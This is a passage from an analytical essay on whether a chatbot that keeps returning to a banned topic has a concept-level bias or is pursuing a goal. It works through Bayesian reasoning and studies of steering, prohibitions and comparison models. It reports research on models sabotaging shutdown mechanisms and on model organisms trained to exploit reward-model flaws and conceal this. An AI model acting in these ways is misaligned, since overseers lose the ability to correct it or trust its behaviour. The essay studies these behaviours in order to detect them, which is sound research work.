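The bias continues to act after the model has begun to correct itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model, given a similar beginning, corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. A model can therefore start to leave a topic and drift back to it because the bias still affects every word it writes. Golden Gate Claude's cycle of apology and relapse fits this pattern, although nobody measured it there.

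The return to the user's question is the part of this experiment that most resembles adaptive pursuit, if any part does. McKenzie and colleagues are cautious even about that. They found that the timing of the correction depends largely on the off-topic text already present, and that about half of the improvement afterwards comes from having on-topic text to continue. They attribute the rest to a sustained resistance to the steering, and they only partly understand this resistance. The steered topic, by contrast, came back because the researchers kept steering the model toward it.

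### Telling an ordinary model not to mention something

Golden Gate Claude had an extreme bias, so it is also useful to know how an ordinary model, with no special bias toward a topic, behaves when that topic is banned. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is based on the well-known psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear find it harder to avoid thinking of one.

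They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and 136 prompts that set a scene, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each prompt appeared in five conditions:

- with nothing added;
- with an instruction to include the concept;
- with an instruction not to mention it by name;
- with an instruction not to mention or allude to a description of it, such as a large white mammal living in arctic regions;
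- with an instruction not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

Llama-3.1-8B's outputs named the concept in 48.3% of cases when the prompt asked for it and in 10.0% when the prompt added nothing. The reported figure was zero under both the direct and the indirect prohibition.

That zero calls for some caution because the researchers excluded outputs that named a forbidden concept from their analyses of the two prohibitions. The direct prohibition has 375 outputs and the indirect one has 380, compared with 408 in each of the other conditions. If the missing outputs are the ones that broke the rule, the model named the concept in about 8% of cases under the direct prohibition and 7% under the indirect one, not far below the 10% with no prohibition.

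To check whether the topic still came through in other words, the researchers scored how close each output was in meaning to the forbidden concept. The direct prohibition raised the score by 0.012 compared with adding nothing (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), about a tenth of the 0.120 increase from asking for the concept outright. The average difference was a little under a quarter of the typical spread of the differences (*d* = 0.23). The indirect prohibition, which never named the concept, had almost the same effect, so repeating the name in the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

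An effect of this size would be invisible in any one reply, and its cause is hard to identify. Telling the model to leave out something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the similarity score more than telling it to leave out the concept itself, such as white bears (0.299 against 0.284). Part of that gap may arise because the prohibited conditions excluded outputs that named the concept, while the unrelated condition kept them. The outputs with no added instruction could also name the concept, so the difference of 0.012 would understate the effect. Applying the same exclusions to every condition might therefore show a larger effect, or show that any prohibition produces it.

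In the researchers' examples, models told not to mention self-harm often turned to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care, as one would expect from a concept-level account. But a prompt that already calls for the subject can lead to these topics on its own, just as someone asked to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives can still mention chopping boards.

The traces were much stronger inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect a concept in a model's activations and score its presence from 0 to 1. At the fourth layer, the average score at the positions associated with the concept was almost the same under the direct prohibition (0.88) as when the prompt asked for the concept (0.87), compared with 0.07 with nothing added.

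This is less surprising than it sounds, because the prohibition itself names the concept and the model has to process it. The indirect prohibition is a better test. It gave an average score of 0.55 in the Llama model, between 0.14 with nothing added and 0.77 for a direct request, and models from two other families showed the same order. But a phrase about a large white arctic mammal still introduces the bear without naming it. The researchers put the topic into the model's input in every version of the prohibition, so a trace of it inside the model does not show that the model was already attached to the topic. The probes also do not show that the trace influenced what the model wrote, and the researchers describe the evidence on that point as correlational.

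An instruction that forbids a topic can leave it active inside an ordinary model and perhaps nudge the output slightly towards it. The nudge measured in the study is far too small to explain a chatbot that fills its replies with near-synonyms under such a ban. A strong bias that existed before the ban is a better explanation.

### A blocklist in daily use

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) audited a chatbot in everyday use, rather than one given short, artificial laboratory prompts. Ikeda and Ishikawa built the chatbot, a companion called Lita, on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Lita chatted in Japanese with nine of their colleagues for about a month and often started the conversations. Its standing instructions told it to act as a child in the last years of primary school and forbade poetic language.

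The ban began as a single line telling Lita not to become "poem-like". The output in early trials was still too poetic, so the first author replaced the line with a list of forbidden expressions and worked examples, then refined the list. The final version named nine expressions.

Lita also kept a private record of what it had "noticed" about itself, and the instructions for writing that record did not include the ban. The forbidden expressions appeared in 17.4% of its entries, but in only 1.1% of Lita's replies and 0.9% of the messages with which it opened a conversation. The nine colleagues never used them. These figures do not compare Lita before and after a ban, and notes about oneself probably invite more lyrical language than a chat at work does. Still, the large gap suggests that Lita mostly obeyed the list. The instructions also forbade ellipses, but these still appeared in 13.0%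 of its replies.

Words about sights, sounds and other sensations, which were not on the list, remained common. Relative to text length, Lita used them 2.1 to 2.2 times as often as its human partners. The difference was clearest for words about sound, which appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of the messages from participants. One participant wrote that Lita had a strong fixation on sound and that its topics became skewed over time.

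This looks like the pattern in the table of goblins, in which the listed expressions nearly disappear but related ones remain. However, sensory words were about half as frequent per thousand characters in Lita's messages as in its private record, so the instruction, the childish character or the difference between chat and notes may have reduced them too. People are also an imperfect baseline for judging whether Lita had an unusual bias towards sensory language. A better one would be the same model with the same character and no history of poetic output, but the researchers had no such model. They also drew up the sensory categories after the fact, from a criticism that a participant had sent them.

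Lita's memory is another possible cause of the bias. For each message, the software inserted eight entries from the private record into the prompt, and a fault meant that these were always the oldest entries still in storage. Nearly half of all the entries in the record contained sensory words. Lita therefore processed a small sample of its own lyrical notes each time it wrote a message, and some of its bias toward sounds may have come from them. Ikeda and Ishikawa do not test this. If this explanation is right, the bias was partly in the prompt, and deleting the notes would have weakened it without any change to the model.

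The researchers had already caught a similar mistake. In the private record, 99.5% of the 184 entries opened with one of two stock phrases, and 85.3% ended with words to the effect of "I realized". They first took this as a sign that the underlying model's own style was showing through despite the instructions. They withdrew that reading after finding that the prompt for the record gave those two openings as examples and asked the model to write down what it had noticed. They kept a narrower reading, that a chatbot can satisfy a list of forbidden words without changing its general manner of speaking.

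Here the people who wrote the prompt and could read every log still mistook repetition of their own wording for a disposition of the model. A user who suspects a chatbot of pursuing a topic usually can't see its standing instructions or stored notes. Two of Lita's users complained that it kept raising the same subjects, and one of them thought this was because it had forgotten the earlier conversation. Lita's memory gives some support to that kind of explanation, since two of its three long-term stores never combined new entries with old ones. A program can keep returning to a topic because it doesn't keep track of having raised it, and banning a word wouldn't reveal that.

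## How much evidence of pursuit is left?

The return of a topic after a word ban can't settle whether a concept-level prior or adaptive pursuit is at work, but it can make one explanation more probable. The size of that change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) calls this ratio a Bayes factor and gives the rule for using it. The odds on an explanation after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25.

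### One ban, worked through

Suppose a developer bans "goblin" at decoding time, and the next reply mentions a gremlin, an imp or a troll at least once. In the earlier invented example, where a reply had five places for a creature, the chance of this was about 0.85 with a concept-level prior and 0.135 with a word-level prior. No formula gives the chance under adaptive pursuit, but 0.95 seems a fair guess, since a chatbot trying to bring up goblins would usually switch to another creature but might occasionally try something else.

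The likelihood ratio for pursuit against the word-level prior is 0.95/0.135, or about 7. Against the concept-level prior it is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. On Kass and Raftery's rough scale, a ratio between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, and a ratio below 3 is hardly worth mentioning.

To turn these ratios into a probability of pursuit, the developer also needs a starting probability for each explanation. Suppose these are 0.2 for pursuit and 0.4 for each kind of bias. The developer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a return under that explanation, then divides each of the three products by their sum, 0.584, to get the new probabilities.

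| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a return | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pursuit | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.33 |
| Concept-level prior | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.340 | 0.58 |
| Word-level prior | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.09 |

The odds rule gives the same answer. If the chatbot is not pursuing goblins, the two kinds of bias are equally likely, so the chance of a return is the average of 0.85 and 0.135, or about 0.49. A return is therefore about 1.9 times as likely if the chatbot is pursuing goblins as if it is not. This raises the odds of pursuit from 0.25 to 0.48, which is a probability of 0.33.

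Now suppose the developer doesn't consider a concept-level prior and starts with 0.2 for pursuit and 0.8 for a word-level prior. The products are 0.190 and 0.108, so the probability of pursuit rises to 0.190/0.298, or about 0.64. The developer now concludes from the same behavior that the chatbot is probably pursuing goblins.

The difference arises because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The gremlin undermines the word-level prior, and the probability this explanation loses must go to the remaining ones. With only two explanations on the list, all of it goes to pursuit. Similarly, in an example from the same encyclopedia, doctors cannot consider a new disease as a cause of their patients' symptoms until someone discovers it.

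AI research already has a case of this kind. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. The experimenters discussed this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task.

The figure of 0.95 is also easy to mistake for the probability that the chatbot is pursuing goblins. Pigliucci's *probability of gremlins* (2008) quotes an example of this confusion from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Gremlins bowling in the attic would very probably make a noise, but hearing a noise in the attic doesn't make it probable that gremlins are bowling there.

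### How the answer moves

All of these inputs are guesses, so it matters which of them the answer depends on. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Probability of pursuit after a return |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.33 |
| A pursuing chatbot always returns to the topic (1 instead of 0.95) | 0.34 |
| A pursuing chatbot returns half the time (0.5) | 0.20 |
| The concept-level prior is weaker (0.5 instead of 0.85) | 0.43 |
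| Starting probabilities: pursuit 0.2, concept 0.7, word 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Starting probabilities: pursuit 0.2, concept 0.1, word 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Starting probabilities: pursuit 0.02, concept 0.49, word 0.49 | 0.04 |

Making the pursuing chatbot more skilful hardly helps, because 0.95 is already close to the maximum. The plausibility of a concept-level prior before the ban matters much more. In the GPT-5.5 case it was fairly plausible, because OpenAI had found several creature words among the model's tics without banning anything, so a habit confined to "goblin" was already unlikely. Banning that one word would have ruled out little, and the return of other creatures would have changed the probability of pursuit only slightly, as in the row that ends at 0.24.

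A return to the topic would count against pursuit only if a pursuing chatbot brought the topic back less than about 49% of the time. A chatbot that wants to talk about goblins is unlikely to return to them so rarely, though one that uses them only to charm people might. Route-finding is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is pursuing the topic itself.

The concept-level prior also gains support, rising from 0.40 to 0.58, but fitting the evidence well does not establish it either. *why did my model do that*, a LessWrong post on diagnosing worrying behaviour, made the same point about OpenAI's model o3. It said that confusion over what the user wanted was consistent with all the evidence on o3's behaviour, but that the evidence was far from conclusive.

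### Many synonyms, one cause

Suppose the chatbot writes "gremlin" in one reply, "imp" in the next and "troll" in a third. Counting these as three independent confirmations would overstate the evidence, because the developer would cube the ratio of 7 and get about 350. If the developer also left out the concept-level prior, the probability of pursuit would rise from 0.2 to 0.99.

The figure of 350 is about right as a measure of the evidence against a word-level prior, and three such replies reduce the probability of that explanation to well under 1%. But it greatly overstates the evidence for pursuit, because a single concept-level prior makes all three words likely. Sober gives an example of this in *The probabilistic turn*, a chapter on probability and simplicity. Suppose half of all coins have two heads and the other half have two tails. If you pick a coin at random and toss it twice,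 the chance of heads is 1/2 on each toss, but the chance of two heads is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 you would get with ordinary coins. You know which coin you have after the first toss, so the second adds nothing. Similarly, the first gremlin suggests that the habit is broader than one word, and the imps and trolls that follow add little evidence.

A subtler version of the mistake is to treat 0.95 and 0.85 as exact. If they were, even the small ratio of 1.1 would compound, and 20 replies in a row that returned to the topic would favour pursuit over the concept-level prior by about 9 to 1. But nobody knows in advance how strong the bias is. Suppose that 0.85 is the average of two equally plausible strengths, one that brings the topic back 75% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time. Twenty returns practically rule out the weaker bias, but the stronger one would bring the topic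 back exactly as often as pursuit would. The ratio therefore levels off at 2 and the probability of pursuit at 0.5, however many more replies the developer collects.

Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent either. *Semantic Gravity Wells* collected 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts and calculated its margins of error by resampling prompts rather than individual answers. Someone testing a ban should likewise count conversations that began from different prompts, because later mentions of gremlins in a conversation may all follow from the first.

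### When the topic doesn't return

If the chatbot stops mentioning creatures after a decoding-time ban, the same numbers count strongly against pursuit. The chance of this happening is 0.05 under pursuit, 0.15 under the concept-level prior and 0.865 under the word-level prior. The probability of pursuit therefore falls from 0.2 to about 0.02, and that of the word-level prior rises to 0.83. This assumes that a pursuing chatbot would keep mentioning creatures. If it would ask about bedtime stories instead half the time, a count of creature words would miss those cases, and the probability of pursuit would stay at 0.2.

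Silence after an instruction is much weaker evidence. Suppose that each kind of chatbot obeys nine times out of ten by dropping the subject altogether, and otherwise behaves as it would under a decoding-time ban. The chance of silence is then above 0.9 under all three explanations, so silence lowers the probability of pursuit only from 0.20 to 0.19. Obedience doesn't rule out a goal or a bias. A chatbot with a goal may obey because its training to follow instructions outweighs the goal, or because disobeying would hinder the goal later. A biased chatbot may obey because the instruction makes the whole subject less probable.

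A chatbot can't disobey a decoding-time ban, so the developer can't infer anything about its willingness to cooperate from the absence of the banned word. *Don't Say It!*, the study of models playing Taboo, tested both bans of this kind and an instruction. The models had to describe a word on an Italian game card without using the forbidden words or their relatives. With neither a ban nor an instruction, 34.0% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, happened to follow the rules. An instruction raised this to 91.2%, and two methods of blocking the words during generation raised it to 96.4% and 98.5%. Nearly all the remaining failures under blocking came from giving away the answer, not from using a forbidden word.

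The instruction also seems to have suppressed more than the listed words. When another copy of Gemma tried to guess the answers, its ten most likely guesses included the right one for 11.3% of the descriptions written under instruction and 17.0% of those written with the method that scored 96.4%. The researchers suggest that an instructed model becomes overcautious and vague, while blocking makes it use less obvious but more precise paraphrases. A chatbot that goes silent after an instruction may be showing the same caution, whatever caused the habit.

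Disobeying a ban isn't a sign of a goal either. In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules 97.4% of the time when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it could not, and that difference is unlikely to come from a change in its goals. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gave a small Qwen model questions with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that answer. The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when the forbidden word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. A strong enough habit could also make a model break a ban, although avoiding the one obvious answer to a question is harder than avoiding a stray metaphor.

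### Measuring the chances

Developers could replace the guessed probabilities with measured ones by running the same ban on *comparison models*, whose habits or goals they have installed themselves. Four versions of one underlying model would cover the explanations so far:

- An unaltered version would show how often the prompts themselves call for a gremlin or a troll.
- A version with a raised probability for the word "goblin" would stand in for a word-level prior. If the developer raises it by adding a bias to the word's tokens, a decoding-time ban cancels the change completely and leaves the unaltered model, so this version is mainly useful for testing instructions.
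- A version fine-tuned or steered towards goblins as a concept, in the way that Anthropic steered Golden Gate Claude towards the bridge, would stand in for a concept-level prior.
- A version instructed to get the user talking about goblins, by whatever means, would stand in for pursuit.

Before the ban, each altered version should say "goblin" about as often as the suspect chatbot does. Otherwise, a difference after the ban may only reflect a weaker habit. The developer then applies the ban and records how often each chatbot returns to the topic in any wording. The sample has to be large because, if the true rates are 95% and 85%, 20 prompts per chatbot would give about 19 and 17 returns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 prompts per chatbot, the expected counts are 190 and 170, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

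The instructed version is the least satisfactory of the four because its goal is written in the prompt. A model that acquired its goal in training might behave quite differently, and might be more cautious about being noticed.

Anyone with access to Codex could have made a simpler comparison by running the same tasks with and without the line about goblins, since OpenAI published a command that starts the program without it. This would measure the instruction's effect. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* has the closest thing to a public result. It reports that GPT-5.5 also used more words like "gremlin" and "troll" on the model-ranking site LMArena, where it ran without such an instruction. That confirms the habit but doesn't help explain it.

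### Models with an installed goblin habit

The goblin models that Zhao and colleagues built could serve as comparisons. To make the training replies, the researchers told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to always include "Goblin" when answering 10,000 varied user requests, and kept only the replies that contained the word. One reply, to a user who asked the time in Perth, includes some "ancient wisdom of the goblins" about clocks.

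The models learned this habit from imitation, not reward, but it is less clear whether they learned only to produce one word or also picked up a broader tendency toward folklore or playfulness. Zhao and colleagues counted only the word "goblin". Banning that word in these models and counting how often they mention gremlins and trolls would show which kind of prior they have, and so which explanation they can be used to represent.

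In Qwen3-4B, as in the Llama model, how far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With some other training prompts, the rates were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a *default persona*, the character a model has when no system prompt gives it another. Training that changes this shared character should affect the model's behaviour under every prompt. To test this, they measured how far each of 15 training prompts moved the model's internal activations from their state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved them, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. Across four behaviours, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.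 They also repeated the helpful-assistant training with a penalty for changing how the model behaved without a system prompt. Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts dropped from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

Anyone comparing models under a ban should therefore give them all the same system prompt, since the prompt alone can determine whether a model mentions goblins constantly or almost never. This also makes it harder to tell why a model stops mentioning goblins after a ban. Adding the ban changes the system prompt, and a habit closely tied to the old prompt might fade because of that change, whether or not the model follows the instruction. However, the study replaced the whole prompt each time, and adding a single line would presumably have less effect.

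### Checking the comparison models

A comparison model is useful only if it has the habit or goal its makers meant to install. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained some on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Across 50 test scenarios per model, all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

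They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which did less well on a stricter test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required a model to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and to do so at least 20 percentage points more often than unaltered Qwen3-14B, after allowing for sampling error. Only 7 of the 13 models tested passed. A developer who assumed that a "concept-level" model had the intended bias, when the training had barely worked, would see few gremlins after the ban and conclude that a bias seldom brings a topic back after a ban. The topic's return in the suspect chatbot would then look like much stronger evidence of pursuit than it is.

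How a bias is installed also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate their models, and it found hidden behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in those trained on demonstrations. Two models with nominally the same bias, installed in different ways, might also respond differently to a ban, so it would be safer to install the bias in more than one way and use the range of results.

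Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the content of the training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to other questions then counted as misaligned. A fifth comparison model, fine-tuned on an unrelated subject, would show how much of the behaviour after a ban comes from fine-tuning itself.

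The count of returns also depends on who or what judges whether a reply has returned to the topic. Gupta and colleagues scored the same model outputs repeatedly, changing only the AI judge and the cut-off for a positive score, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between 0.85 and 0.95, so changing the judge and the cut-off could create or erase most of the difference between a bias and a goal.

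## Does forbidding the whole subject tell a bias from a goal?

A semantic block forbids a subject in any wording, so the chatbot can't get round it with synonyms as it can with a word ban. A chatbot that only has a bias towards the concept should then bring up closely related subjects that are still allowed, whereas one pursuing the topic might do something that has little to do with goblins but gets the user to mention them.

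### Three ways to block a subject

The easiest way to forbid a whole subject is with an instruction, like the final clause of the Codex line. The model then has to infer what belongs to the subject, and the instruction competes with the bias at every word.

A developer can also have a second model judge each reply by its meaning. The software discards any reply that this model classifies as being about creatures and draws another. If the chatbot isn't told about the rejection, each draw starts afresh, and the probability of every acceptable reply is its original probability divided by 1 − *P*(rejected). This is the same rescaling as for a word ban, applied to whole replies, and the chatbot cannot adapt to it.

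Most creatures that remain in accepted replies are there because the judge missed them. Suppose that 60% of a biased chatbot's replies mention a creature, and that the judge catches 95% of these and never rejects an innocent reply. Creatures then remain in 0.03/0.43, or about 7%, of the accepted replies. For a chatbot that mentions creatures in only 5% of its replies, the figure is about 0.3%. The biased chatbot seems to get creatures past the judge far more often, but only because the judge has more mentions to catch and so misses more of them.

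Researchers with access to a model's activations can instead suppress the internal pattern for the subject. But suppressing it completely would be a poor test, because a chatbot that pursues goblins as a topic presumably needs some representation of goblins. Removing that representation would disable the pursuit along with the bias.

### What should get past the block

The earlier formula for a concept-level prior multiplies a word's weight by exp(*β* · *s*), with *β* about 4.1 in the goblin example. Suppose a block removes every word with a closeness *s* of 0.5 or more, including all four creatures in that example. A word with a closeness of 0.4, perhaps "mischief", still has about five times the weight it would have without the bias. The factor is a little over two at 0.2 and one at 0. The chatbot should therefore drift to near neighbours of the topic, and less so to words more distant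 in meaning. An instruction may also suppress the nearest neighbours, and the drift would then peak slightly farther out.

If the chatbot were pursuing the topic, we wouldn't expect this gradual fading. A chatbot that wants users to talk about goblins could still ask, "What would you call a bug like this?", and many users would answer "a gremlin", as with the earlier question about bedtime stories.

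### Scoring closeness and usefulness separately

This suggests giving every candidate reply two scores. *Closeness*, *s*(*r*), is how near reply *r* is in meaning to the topic. *Usefulness*, *u*(*r*), is how much more often users raise the topic after that reply than after a neutral one. A developer could estimate usefulness by showing each reply to 100 simulated users. If 30 of them then mention goblins, compared with 2 after a neutral reply, the usefulness is 0.28. The developer can then fit an extended version of the formula:

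*p*(*r*) = *p*₀(*r*) · exp(*β* · *s*(*r*) + *γ* · *u*(*r*)) / *Z*

Here *p*₀ and *Z* are defined as before, but for whole replies. A pure concept-level prior has positive *β* and zero *γ*, while pursuit has positive *γ*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer writes 400 sets of four replies to people reporting software faults. Each set contains one reply of each kind:

- close and useful, such as a remark that something out of a fairy tale must be living in the server;
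- close but not useful, such as a comparison of the log file to a damp cave;
- distant but useful, such as asking what the user would call the bug;
- distant and not useful, such as advice to check line 40.

The developer adjusts the replies until a model without the habit picks each kind 100 times. If closeness triples a reply's weight in a biased model, and usefulness triples it in a model pursuing the topic, the expected counts are as follows.

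| Reply chosen | No habit | Concept-level prior | Pursuit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and useful | 100 | 150 | 150 | 225 |
| Close, not useful | 100 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Distant but useful | 100 | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Distant, not useful | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

A biased model and a pursuing model choose the fairy-tale remark equally often, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though it is the response most likely to alarm a reader. The ratio is 3 in favour of pursuit each time the model asks what to call the bug, and 3 in favour of a bias each time it chooses a damp cave.

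Closeness and usefulness usually go together, because people tend to talk about goblins when someone else is talking about something like goblins. Suppose the developer collects 400 ordinary replies. Without the habit, 180 would be close and useful, 180 would be neither, 20 would be close but not useful, and 20 would be distant but useful. With the same tripling, the last two numbers would become 30 and 10 for a biased model, and 10 and 30 for a pursuing model. The two models would produce the other 360 replies in identical proportions. The developer therefore has to write or search for replies of the two mixed kinds, because normal conversation contains few of them.

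The two scores diverge in Adversarial Taboo, a party game from *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) in which an attacker gets a secret word and tries to make a defender say it in conversation. Under the rules in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), the attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it, and the defender wins by guessing it first. A very close hint gives the word away, so the attacker often does better with a less closely related remark. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 32,000 dialogues from the game for training, notes that attackers have to model the defender's suspicions and adapt to them. A chatbot with only a bias towards the word should do badly at the game, because it would keep producing hints that give the word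 away.

A positive *γ* would not be conclusive either. Training might have rewarded questions that happened to lead to goblins, and the model might now ask them out of habit. To check this, a developer could test a question that leads to goblins with only one of two users. The prompt might say that Anna's cat is called Goblin and Ben's is called Biscuit, and then identify the user as one or the other. The two prompts would be almost identical, but asking about the user's cat would lead to the topic only with Anna. A strong bias could still make the model ask about Anna's cat more often because of its name, so the developer would also need to run the comparison on a model with a known concept-level prior.

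The test also needs a comparison model that steers conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues included one in AuditBench, trained to get users emotionally attached by steering towards emotional connection. Its training could have left it sensitive to what makes users attached, or only given it a habit of emotional language. Scoring its replies for closeness and usefulness would help show which.

### Taboo with an assigned goal

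*Don't Say It!* shows what models do under a ban when researchers have given them a goal, in this case getting someone to guess the word on each of 194 Italian Taboo cards. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. A guess counts as correct if the start of the right word is among the guessing model's ten most likely answers.

| Method | Followed the rules | Gemma guessed the word | gpt-oss-20b guessed the word |
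|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Each finished word checked | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal suppression | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Only the internal suppression targeted meaning. The other methods covered the forbidden words and their related grammatical forms. In the method that checked each finished word, the software went back and tried again after a violation, much as it would with a judge of meaning, but it compared only word stems.

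The token bans forced Gemma to paraphrase, and the paraphrases were still somewhat useful. People who saw descriptions by both Gemma and gpt-oss-20b guessed the word 38.1% of the time when the software had blocked words during generation, 31.0% under internal suppression and 23.4% under an instruction. For comparison, people guessed 85% of the words that other people had described in writing.

When a word is banned, a model trying to get it guessed uses expressions close in meaning, just as a model with a concept-level prior would. The game makes this almost inevitable, because a description has to be close to the word to be useful, and each model had a single reply of up to 30 words, which left no room for a less direct approach.

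The models also failed in ways that would have hidden their goal from an observer. With words blocked during generation, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. Under internal suppression, it described a hard bump on the skin. The researchers flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate. A chatbot that leaves the topic after a block may therefore still have been trying to stay on it.

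### Why internal suppression leaks

Under internal suppression, 31.4% of Gemma's descriptions still contained a forbidden word, and another 11.9% contained only a grammatical relative of one. Much of this is due to how the researchers built the block. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's activations into many patterns called features. For each forbidden word, they ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word, and picked the feature that responded most strongly. They then averaged the features for all the forbidden words on a card and pushed the activations at layer 29 of 34 away from that average.

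A model may represent a concept through many features, and this method finds only one of them. Averaging also weakens the push against each word, and the remaining layers can partly restore what the push removed. The researchers point out that a feature that responds to a word may have little influence on whether the model says it. The prompt also still required Gemma to describe a target word, and the forbidden words are the obvious ones to use.

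More forbidden words may have got through than the compliance figure shows. Under suppression, 44.8% of the descriptions in the human guessing study switched at least partly out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6.3% when the software blocked words during generation. A forbidden word in English would probably have passed a check designed for Italian. The researchers think the intervention disrupted the model's use of language, although a reader might mistake the switch for a clever way round the block. Some of the chosen features may have been partly about Italian itself.

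More thorough suppression works better, though not completely. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied Llama 3.3 70B's habit of asking for clarification when it could answer. He found a direction in the model's activations that separated asking from answering, and removed it at all 80 layers so that later layers could not restore it. In two trials, each on a different set of 50 prompts, clarification requests fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left them at 19 and 23. A few mentions of goblins after internal suppression could therefore be left over from the original bias.

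### Habits linked by an objective

Marks and colleagues built the version of Claude with a hidden goal for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained it to exploit fictitious flaws in reward models, the models that score outputs during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives two of the 52 false beliefs it learned: that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish, and that they penalise nullable types, a feature of the programming language Kotlin.

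Chocolate and Kotlin have almost nothing in common except that both supposedly affect reward models' scores. This makes the model a useful contrast to the goblin habit. If a developer blocked the subject of chocolate, a bias towards chocolate should still show up in related details such as caramel and cocoa-coloured icing. A model pursuing a high score should instead switch to something else that supposedly raises the score, such as recommending a film at the end of the recipe. But this model already recommended films before any block, so film recommendations would count as evidence only if they became more frequent afterwards. Neither *Diff Mining* nor the replication described below includes this test.

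In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing the flaws. They then generated several replies to each prompt, counted how many flaws each reply exploited, and trained the model to prefer the replies with the highest counts to those with the lowest. They kept five flaws out of this preference training by removing every example in which one of them applied, as far as their classifier could tell. Finally, they trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

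Preference training made the model exploit the five held-out flaws more often, as well as the ones it had practised. If it had only learned a separate habit for each practised flaw, the held-out flaws would not have been affected. The held-out habits resemble the practised ones only in being behaviours reward models supposedly like, so the model seems to have learned something general about exploiting these preferences.

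The result is weaker evidence of pursuit than it looks, because the documents in the first stage had also described the held-out flaws. The model could have become more likely to do anything those documents said reward models like, without estimating the effects of its words. That would be a concept-level prior, with "things reward models like" as the unusual concept. The researchers also found one internal feature that was active when the model inserted needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and when it processed the documents about the flaws. Either a goal or a broad bias could link these habits through one feature. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

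The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring replies, it exploited the held-out flaws less often than before. They suspect this was because of their filter, which may have left in examples where a held-out flaw applied but the reply did not exploit it. Imitating those examples would have taught the model not to exploit the flaws.

Another check comes closer to separating usefulness from content. The researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which revealed a preference, such as a preference for bullet points. The article attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model pursuing reward should adopt the bullet points mainly when the preference is attributed to a reward model. In the Llama model, the difference between the two cases was small, and the margins of error largely overlapped.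 In the original Claude model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. This is some evidence that the original model was pursuing reward, but very little that the Llama replication was.

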